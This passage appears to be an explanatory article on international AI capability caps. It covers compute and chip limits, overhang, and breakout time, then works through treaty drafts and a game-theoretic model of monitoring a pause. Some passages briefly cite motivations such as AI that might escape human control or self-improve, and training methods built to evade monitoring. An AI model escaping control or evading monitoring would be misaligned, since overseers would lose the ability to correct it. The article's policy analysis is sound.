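# Growing overhang beneath long-lived AI capability caps

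## What a capability cap holds still and what keeps changing beneath it

A capability cap is an agreed ceiling on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become. Governments could set the ceiling directly, by forbidding systems above a certain level of skill, or indirectly, by limiting something developers need to build such systems. Proponents mostly want time to learn how to control systems that might help someone make a biological weapon or might escape human control. No such agreement is in force, so the debate relies on proposals and scenarios. In one scenario, Plan A by the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses Plan A to ask how long such a pause could hold.

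A capability cap stays where the parties set it, but over five years, a long time in AI, chips become more numerous and methods improve. Whether this makes an old cap weak depends on exactly what the cap holds constant.

### Compute, methods and chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and written in powers of ten. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses ten times as much compute as one of 10²⁵, a difference of one order of magnitude. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Nvidia's H100, which researchers commonly use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% of that speed perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

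When the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of this compute went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Compute was then a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Developers now rely heavily on other techniques, such as training a model on the output of a stronger one (distillation) or on problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Regulators' counts often leave out the compute used for these techniques.

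Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method cuts compute by a factor of three, a developer who needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model now needs 10²⁵, or can use the original amount to get a better model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the yearly gain from threefold to sixtyfold. A single yearly figure also leaves out the effect of scale, since many methods save little compute on small training runs and a lot on large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the made-up example of a network design that cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵.

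The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total stock of AI chips in the world's data centres tripled in 2025. A cap on new models might reduce demand for chips, but companies also buy them to serve customers with existing models, so the stock would probably keep growing unless an agreement limited it.

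### Three kinds of cap

A compute cap forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the ceilings in existing proposals lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. A compute cap is appealing because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run without judging how capable a model is. Training a model is also much easier to monitor than running one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a handful can run it.

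The weakness of a compute cap is that the models it permits keep getting better. Something close to this has already happened with a compute threshold proposed for regulatory oversight, though not for a ban. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) also reports that Anthropic, which had once backed 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, has recommended 10²⁵ since June. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the disclosure as very bad news for any treaty that relies on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest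 models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov is right to focus on dangerous capabilities, because improvements in models below a compute cap make the cap fail only when those models become dangerous.

Under a cap on measured capability, the parties instead agree on a level of performance and let nobody train past it, however little compute that would take. Plan A's halt at the level of top human experts is a cap of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more modest, voluntary version in which laboratories would each adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text before any further training), and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the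 frontier* but pointed out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore gain new skills in that later stage without crossing a limit based on pretraining loss.

Even if the measurement is good, passing the cap gets cheaper while the visible models stay the same year after year and the agreement looks as sound as when it was signed. Gan calls this hidden, growing ability to pass the cap "latent breakout capacity" and concludes that the visible gap between two rivals is a poor measure of how much time either has to react.

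A chip cap limits how many AI chips exist, or how many any one party may hold. It stops the stock from growing, but methods can still improve. It also limits the speed of computation rather than the total, since an owner who trains for two years instead of one gets twice the compute from the same chips. If the agreement counts chips rather than FLOP/s, each new generation of replacement chips also raises the effective limit on speed.

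A chip cap alone therefore lets permitted models improve much as a compute cap does, and it makes most sense together with a limit on the models. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, gives a rough idea of how the two limits trade off. A pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips per holder might be about as safe as one that permits only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and 2N chips.

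### Overhang, breakout time and response window

Overhang is the gap between the capability a cap allows and what someone could quickly build with existing chips and methods. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. Part of it is compute overhang, which comes from existing chips that developers are not allowed to use to exceed the cap. The rest is algorithmic overhang, which comes from better methods that researchers know, or could easily find, but do not apply.

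The type of cap determines which parts of the overhang grow. Suppose the chip stock triples each year, methods improve sixfold a year, and the largest training run a violator could carry out grows in proportion to the chip stock. Under a compute cap, developers can use the better methods in their permitted models, so the overhang grows only about threefold a year. Under a cap on measured capability, they can't use those methods to make permitted models more capable, so the overhang grows eighteenfold a year. Freezing the chip stock as well would reduce that growth to sixfold.

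These gaps are theoretical. AI Impacts asks whether a laboratory that had stopped making larger training runs could jump straight to where it would otherwise have been, or would only resume at its old pace. It puts the answer somewhere in between, because a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better for a team that did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Overhang is harmless while nobody can act on it, but it matters if the cap ends suddenly or if someone defects by breaking the cap while others keep to it.

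Breakout time is how long a defector would need to get from the permitted level to a stated goal. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, and *AI breakout time* proposes designing AI pauses on the same principle. The response window is the time in which the other parties can still detect a breach and respond effectively. It can be no longer than the breakout time, and it is shorter if the response takes time to carry out. For example, if a secret project needs six months and the response takes three, discovering the project in month five leaves too little time to stop it.

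The phrase "stated goal" needs care, because people use "breakout" for at least three different things:

- reaching a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen;
- overtaking a rival whose programme stands frozen under the agreement;
- gaining a lead large enough to be decisive.

The time needed to reach the first goal depends on how far below the dangerous level the parties set the cap, not on rivals. For the other two goals, it depends on the rival's position. In Gan's illustrative model, a country that started six months behind and breaks out two years into a pause needs 5.74 months to overtake the frozen leader. If two countries are equal, and a decisive lead means as much progress as full-speed development makes in its first 12 months, the time is 3.86 months. If merely passing an equal counts as breakout, the time is zero, since any secret advance puts the cheat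 ahead at once. A breakout time therefore means very little unless the goal is specified.

### How long a fixed compute cap lasts

An illustrative example, with round numbers that nobody has measured, shows how a compute cap ages. A dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, and an agreement forbids any run above 10²⁴. The cap sits a factor of 1,000 below the danger. Let r be the factor by which better methods cut the needed compute each year. After t years a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ / rᵗ FLOP, which equals the cap when rᵗ = 1,000. So the cap lasts

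t = log(1,000) / log(r) years.

At r = 3, that is 6.3 years. At r = 6, roughly the rate that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, it is 3.9 years, and at r = 60 it is 1.7 years. After that, building a dangerous model no longer requires breaking the agreement. The same formula works for any other cap if 1,000 is replaced by the ratio of needed compute to permitted compute.

Because the relation is logarithmic, making a cap much stricter extends its life only modestly. Setting the cap ten times lower adds 2.1 years at r = 3, about 1.3 years at r = 6 and less than seven months at r = 60. Halving the logarithm of r doubles the life of any cap, which is why some proposals restrict research as well as training.

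The weakest assumption here is that r is constant. If many methods save little compute at small scale, as Davidson describes, then methods that work at 10²⁷ FLOP may not work at 10²⁴, and the cap would last longer than the formula predicts. McCandlish expects the opposite effect, since progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

### A larger gain and a shorter breakout

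Progress changes a defector's position in two easily confused ways long before the needed compute reaches the cap.

One is a larger gain from defecting. If r = 6 and a cheat can train with 10²⁷ FLOP, then two years into the agreement that run yields what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. The cheat's advantage over others again depends on the cap. Rivals under a compute cap also have the better methods, so the cheat's advantage is still the 1,000-fold difference in compute. If the agreement instead froze its members at the level that 10²⁴ FLOP could reach on the first day, the effective advantage is now 36,000-fold.

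The other is a shorter breakout, which leaves less time for anyone to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 H100s if its owner took care to conceal it. Running at 40% of top speed, such a site would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it is hardly a threat on the first day of the agreement. At r = 6, it could train the same dangerous model in 16 months after one year and in 80 days after two, without adding any chips. The number of parties able to try also grows, because smaller sites suffice.

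A larger gain makes cheating more tempting, while a shorter breakout time makes it harder to stop, and one can change without the other. For example, better methods may let a group that wants one particular weapon get it sooner, but the group gains nothing extra from being able to go far beyond that point. Faster inspection can make up for a shorter breakout time, at least until that time becomes too short for any inspectorate, but it doesn't reduce what a successful cheat gains.

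People who study these agreements disagree about how far either effect undermines a cap. Some conclude that a cap left alone weakens every year, so the parties must keep lowering it. Others expect limits on research, a freeze on chips or better monitoring to keep the danger roughly constant. Much of the dispute is about how fast methods would improve under a cap and how much having more chips would help someone who breaks it.

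## The view that a fixed cap weakens and must be tightened

People who want an international limit on AI have expected it to become less effective over time since they wrote the first drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a complete treaty that would ban any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to regulate those above 10²¹. Miotti called both numbers imperfect proxies for danger and wrote that they would have to be lowered as methods improved. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban, and they and a new international agency would decide the size of each cut.

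A companion plan from the same year concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with the sole right to train models above a threshold, also set at 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose compute because chips are physical and easy to count, but conceded that this would work only until methods improved substantially, so they proposed lowering the threshold over time. They also worried that a compute threshold might stop being viable at all once advanced models became small and cheap.

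Hausenloy and colleagues also wanted someone to vet the laboratory's research before it was shared, even with scientists from member countries, because the laboratory itself could weaken the cap. While looking for safer designs, its researchers might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models. If those methods got out, other people could apply them to the largest models they had.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, combines the two plans. MAGIC would set the cap, starting at 10²⁴ FLOP (roughly the size of ChatGPT, by Miotti's estimate), and would keep updating it as new techniques made models more powerful for the same compute.

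### The 2025 draft agreement

Two years later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before knowing how to control it. Their draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China that could hold back AI development for decades.

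The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to disclose the code, the data and the expected compute, and could start only after inspectors from both the United States and China had approved in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training (further training of a finished model) on models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall the downloaded models, but a limit on post-training can stop people from improving them much.

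The ban is deliberately set below the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the threshold is so low. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the team wanted to err on the safe side. An agreement would also take a year or two to come into force, and training methods would improve in the meantime. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one that took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the paper was written. The team would have preferred to cap capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late.

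As long as inspectors find all the large clusters, new methods weaken the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold much more than the better-known ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. In runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list, so nobody could legally use a later invention in a large run. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not be checked. MIRI describes this as two gambles. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods known at the start, and the second is that 10²² FLOP isn't enough even with methods people discover illegally afterwards.

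| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight from (FLOP) | How the limits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | Yearly conference and a new agency |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ | A lower threshold, no figure | Lowered as methods improve |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10²⁴ | A lower threshold, no figure | Updated by MAGIC |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training older models | 10²² | Technical body, with a US and Chinese veto |

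It is odd that the bans all use the same number, since their supporters think it must fall. A cap set at 10²⁴ in late 2023 and lowered to match a threefold yearly gain would have been near 10²³ two years later. One defence is that the estimate of the danger has changed too. In 2023 a model the size of ChatGPT looked like a sensible place to stop, but by 2025 developers had gone well past that size without a catastrophe. A cap should follow the best guess about where danger begins, which can rise as well as fall.

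These proposals are also less independent than they appear in the table, because Miotti wrote or co-wrote three of them. Koopmanschap and Barten found that others have set the ceiling as high as 10²⁷.

Scher and colleagues would let a technical body revise the compute limits, and its head could change them immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council approved it, and each council member, at first only the United States and China, would hold a veto. The team points out that this makes the cap hard to loosen under short-term pressure. Permanent tightening would be just as hard, because if a cut hurt one of the two powers more than the other, that power could withhold approval until the cut lapsed.

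### Why a lower number is not enough

In 2023 the main remedy for a cap that weakens over time was to lower it. By 2025 Scher and colleagues relied much more on stopping the research that weakens it, because of the size of the sites that inspectors must find.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require any cluster of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. If methods improve threefold a year, a cluster a third as large can do the same work a year later. To keep the same assurance, the parties would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The limit would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years, or in a year and a half if methods improved sixfold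 a year. After that, monitoring could have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

So the draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, training methods designed to escape monitoring, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. The team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that both steady progress and unexpected advances could make the agreement unstable. Steady progress at least gives the parties time to notice this, while a single large invention, or an approach to AI that needs few chips, might not.

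Barnett, who also co-wrote the 2025 draft, takes the argument further in *The Closing Window*. He separates two problems that better training methods cause. The first is that a developer who follows the rules in a monitored data centre may be able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows. The parties can fix this by lowering the cap. The second is that someone may be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Lowering the cap does not fix this unless inspectors can also find the smaller clusters.

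Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He considers a refusal to admit inspectors reversible, chips that have spread to unknown locations difficult to recover, and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government can seize hidden chips or reopen talks about inspections, but it can't make people forget a method they have read about, and files describing the method are easy to copy. Each algorithmic advance therefore permanently reduces how long a compute cap stays effective, including advances made before anyone signs an agreement.

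Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He is talking about progress in general, which a compute cap alone does not stop, so his period is much shorter than in the earlier example, where a cap lasted 1.7 years even at the fastest estimated rate of progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects general progress to continue even if the parties set the cap below what developers commonly use. Governments that only want to keep out dangerous models have longer if they start with a wide margin.

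Barnett also describes a loop that could quickly use up such a margin. If limits on research fail, methods improve, and better methods may produce models that can do AI research themselves. Limits aimed at human researchers then achieve much less. He therefore wants governments to act before such models exist, without waiting to learn exactly where the danger lies.

### Setting the cap by breakout time

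Agreeing to a compute cap does not settle how low it should be. The September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran nuclear agreement would set the cap low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the permitted models would need at least two to three years to develop AI that poses a grave danger. The proposal defines this as AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that can help someone attack people with a biological weapon.

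The two to three years include a large margin for error. The author wants one year, which should be enough for slow institutions to react, but doesn't trust anyone's estimate of how fast a rogue project would move. If a project moved three times faster than estimated, a three-year target would still leave one year, while a one-year target would leave only four months.

Setting the cap this way gives lower limits than asking whether the permitted models are safe in themselves. AI models now help researchers build their successors, so the author expects the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model to take less time than the fifth before it. A model 80% of the way there may be harmless but still too good a starting point for building a dangerous one.

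The authority in charge would also lower the cap when circumstances changed. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority would consider ordering the destruction of the best permitted model and falling back to its predecessor. If someone released a powerful model for anyone to download, the authority could not recall it and would instead reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

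By this standard the world had already gone too far. The author expected self-improving AI within one or two years at the pace of September 2026, and so suggested that developers destroy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That would set everyone back only to the level of the best open-weight models, whose weights are already public and which the author put six to eight months behind. Adding those months to the one or two years gives a breakout time of roughly one and a half to two and a half years. This estimate is crude, because the one or two years assume an industry working at full speed, and a secret team would probably be slower. Still, it suggests that deletion alone might not reach the target and that the parties would have to cut chips as well.

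A breakout target ties the cap to what the parties need, which is time to respond, but nobody can measure a breakout time. Two governments that distrust each other can agree on a count of chips, but they would have much more trouble agreeing that the breakout time had dropped from 30 months to 20, especially if the remedy was for one of them to destroy its best model. The parties would probably have to turn the target into limits on compute and chips and then argue about those limits at every review.

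### What tightening costs

As the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave few records. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared chips however low the cap goes, because inspectors can monitor each chip and cut its power if necessary. New chips also remain fairly easy to track, since a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

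They also offer the best reply to this problem. If governments track every new chip from the factory onwards, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This works less well if the cap keeps falling. The initial inventory would cover only clusters above the original threshold, and the 2025 draft lets private owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100s. If the threshold later fell to four, inspectors would have to search for thousands of owners who had never been required to register. Scher and colleagues expect even the threshold of 16 to be hard to enforce, but say it might have to drop to eight.

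Tightening the cap can also take away systems that people use. Lowering a limit on training does not by itself switch off existing models, and the 2025 draft lets people keep using older models partly for this reason. But if the parties lower the limit too late, after someone has legally trained a model that turns out to be dangerous, they must restrict its use or get rid of it. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI.

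Barnett also doubts that deleting a model would work. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A developer could hide a copy, and even an honest developer could not prove that none was left. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This is a serious difficulty for the breakout-time proposal. If one government deletes its best model and its rival secretly keeps a copy, only the honest government's breakout time gets longer.

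The parties would therefore have to make their cuts early, before anyone trains the model they are worried about. Scher and colleagues propose testing models trained within the limits to see how capable they are for the compute used, which would give the parties some warning. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP began to do what used to take 10²⁴, the technical body would know that its limits on research were not fully working. The tests wouldn't reveal methods used only by a secret project.

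Proponents hope to avoid repeated cuts mainly by limiting research, but these limits may be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Barnett adds that a state would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach undetected. Methods for spreading one training run over many small sites would make enforcement even harder.

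This part of the case is also weaker than it was. The 2025 draft assumed that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research to matter much, so it was reasonable to concentrate on people. A year later, the breakout-time proposal's author expected GPT-6 to speed up such research drastically. If a permitted model can do much of the research, inspectors learn less from interviewing 5,000 researchers than they used to.

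The proponents don't need perfect compliance, though. Scher and colleagues note that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and suggest that governments begin with publication and funding. Even imperfect limits could make a cap last much longer. If they reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cap in the earlier example would last about 17 years instead of 3.9. A few secret teams might still make progress, but without the open exchange of results that speeds up the field today.

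The parties' expectations create a further problem. If a developer knows that the cap will fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in six months, it has a strong incentive to train the largest model it can before then. A government already considering cheating might decide that its chances would never be better. These predictions are inferred from incentives, since no such cap exists to observe, but people who study AI agreements have made related points. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips if they saw a prohibition coming. Finke considers the opposite case, an agreement about to expire, and expects developers to spend the final period preparing for a renewed push.

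Emergency cuts that take effect at once, as Scher and colleagues propose, would leave less time for a rush. But they help only if they come as a surprise, and a review held every year or every three years is hard to keep secret. Starting with a low cap and effective limits on research is better protection, because then nobody expects a large cut soon.

A party that objected to a cut could also leave legally. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so that the remaining members would have time to respond to a party newly outside the agreement. He notes that this period might become too long if smaller, quicker building projects were enough to reach the cap. Lowering the cap would make such projects sufficient, so the parties would need to revisit the withdrawal rules each time they lowered it.

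## A model of how growing compute shortens the time to respond

Supporters of tightening worry mainly about better methods. Gan models what happens when methods stay the same and only the number of chips grows. In a scenario taken from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI systems but keep building data centres. The gap stays at six months as long as both comply, but the time the follower would need to overtake the leader in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

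In Gan's main example, the pause holds for just under 19 months when either country might cheat and inspections cost money. That length depends largely on values Gan chose, though some steps of the argument do not.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI systems can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and at 1 they surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The pause in the main example begins at 0, earlier than the halt in Plan A.

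The speed of progress depends on research compute and on how capable the current models are, since they help with the research. Gan assumes that speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the same rule to a single laboratory, which would keep 71% of its pace if it halved its research compute. A country whose compute doubles every six months has four times as much after a year, so its research runs twice as fast.

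The follower also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. According to Epoch AI, this can happen when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a rival's invention from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

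In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. It is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. The follower's own research does not fade. If the leader stops completely and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the capability the follower adds each month through its own research. So u is the ratio of the follower's monthly gain from diffusion to its monthly gain from its own research when the leader stops.

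Suppose, for example, that a follower starts 100 points behind, diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. At first the follower gains 16.6 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But after six months 31 points remain, diffusion adds only about 4 points a month, and the follower's monthly gain is less than half what it was at the start. Closing the rest of the gap takes another six months. A leader with a six-month lead can therefore make no progress for a year before the follower catches up.

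In Gan's full version, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan infers it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. In the simple formula, a four-month lead would put the share at 94% and an eight-month lead would put it at 58%. The think tank Brookings describes the best Chinese models as trailing American ones by "several months or more", which is consistent with any lead between four and eight months.

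### The same gap, but less time

Suppose the follower complies for two years and then secretly restarts its programme. It has the same models as before and the same gap to close, so diffusion is no faster. But it has 16 times as much compute, and its own research runs four times as fast.

In the example with 100 points, doubling the follower's own research cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts the time to 5.1. Gan's figures of 8.61 and 5.74 are slightly higher because they come from the full model, in which compute also grows while the follower catches up. Growing compute speeds up only the follower's own research, which at the start provides less than a fifth of its progress, so the catch-up time does not halve each year.

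Gan's proposed pause lasts three years, and Plan A's lasts five. Extending the full model to four years gives a catch-up time of about two months, if compute keeps doubling every six months.

The catch-up time is the breakout time for overtaking a frozen rival. Gan subtracts the time the leader needs to restart its own programme from the catch-up time to get the leader's response window. In the main example the restart time is zero, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

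### Why a country would cheat

A short window matters only if someone wants to break the agreement, so for each of four cases, Gan gives each country a payoff, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that country.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

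These payoffs are calculated from the following assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond, in which case the country that broke out gets all of it. In a catastrophe, both countries lose both values. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, while pausing subtracts 0.2.

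If two countries cooperate, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one breaks out while its rival waits, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the rival gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If they race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing no matter what the other does. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused.

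Inspections can deter cheating because they let the honest country respond. If it discovers a breach in time, it can restart its own programme, which cuts the cheating country's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat is believable because the honest country also does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. At m = 0.05, discovery would take them 20 months on average. The chance that the programme stays hidden through a response window of w months is e^(−mw).

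Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter. A cheat gets 3.2 if it stays hidden and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time, while an honest country gets 2.5. If q is the chance of staying hidden, cheating does not pay when

3.2q + 1.0(1 − q) ≤ 2.5.

That requires q to be no more than 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%, so inspectors need only a 32% chance of discovering the programme in time. Since q = e^(−mw), mw must be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With a six-month window, m must be twice as high.

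Both countries must also agree to the monitoring. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will therefore accept a rate above m = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556, or one discovery every 18 months.

The agreement works only while the monitoring it needs costs no more than that. The two limits are equal when 0.383 / w = 0.0556, which gives w = 6.89 months, a value Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, the last point at which both countries would agree to enough monitoring.

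| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breach, but the inspections would reduce a country's payoff to 0.699, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. The agreement therefore ends some time before monitoring becomes technically impossible.

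Deterrence provides only limited safety here. Monitoring that is barely enough to deter a breakout would still let 68% of attempts succeed. Even the most monitoring that either country will accept gives inspectors only a 49% chance of discovering a secret programme during the first 12-month window. That is enough to deter governments that compare average payoffs, as Gan assumes, but a leader who is reckless or underestimates the inspectors might still attempt a breakout. To stop nine breakouts in ten, governments would need m = 0.19 on the first day, more than three times what either would accept.

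### What moves the date

Small changes in the inputs can move the end of the agreement by a year or more.

| Change to the main example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
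| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal compute and no diffusion | Never supportable |
| Equal countries, 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. Deterrence doesn't fail at month 31.8, because so little of the 36-month pause remains by then that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, and Gan's game no longer applies. In a longer pause, the same equations imply that deterrence would fail at about month 37. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, more than the 12 months available on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

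Safety research can shorten the critical window without lengthening the follower's catch-up time. Gan considers an agreement that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does and lets each country verify the other's work. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. The same cut would lower the 10% risk in the game to 6.8% and raise the value of cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive, both countries will pay more for inspections, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

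A government can also try to lengthen the catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at the leader's laboratories, raises it to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as controls on chip exports might, raises it to 13.5 months.

### Rivals who are close together

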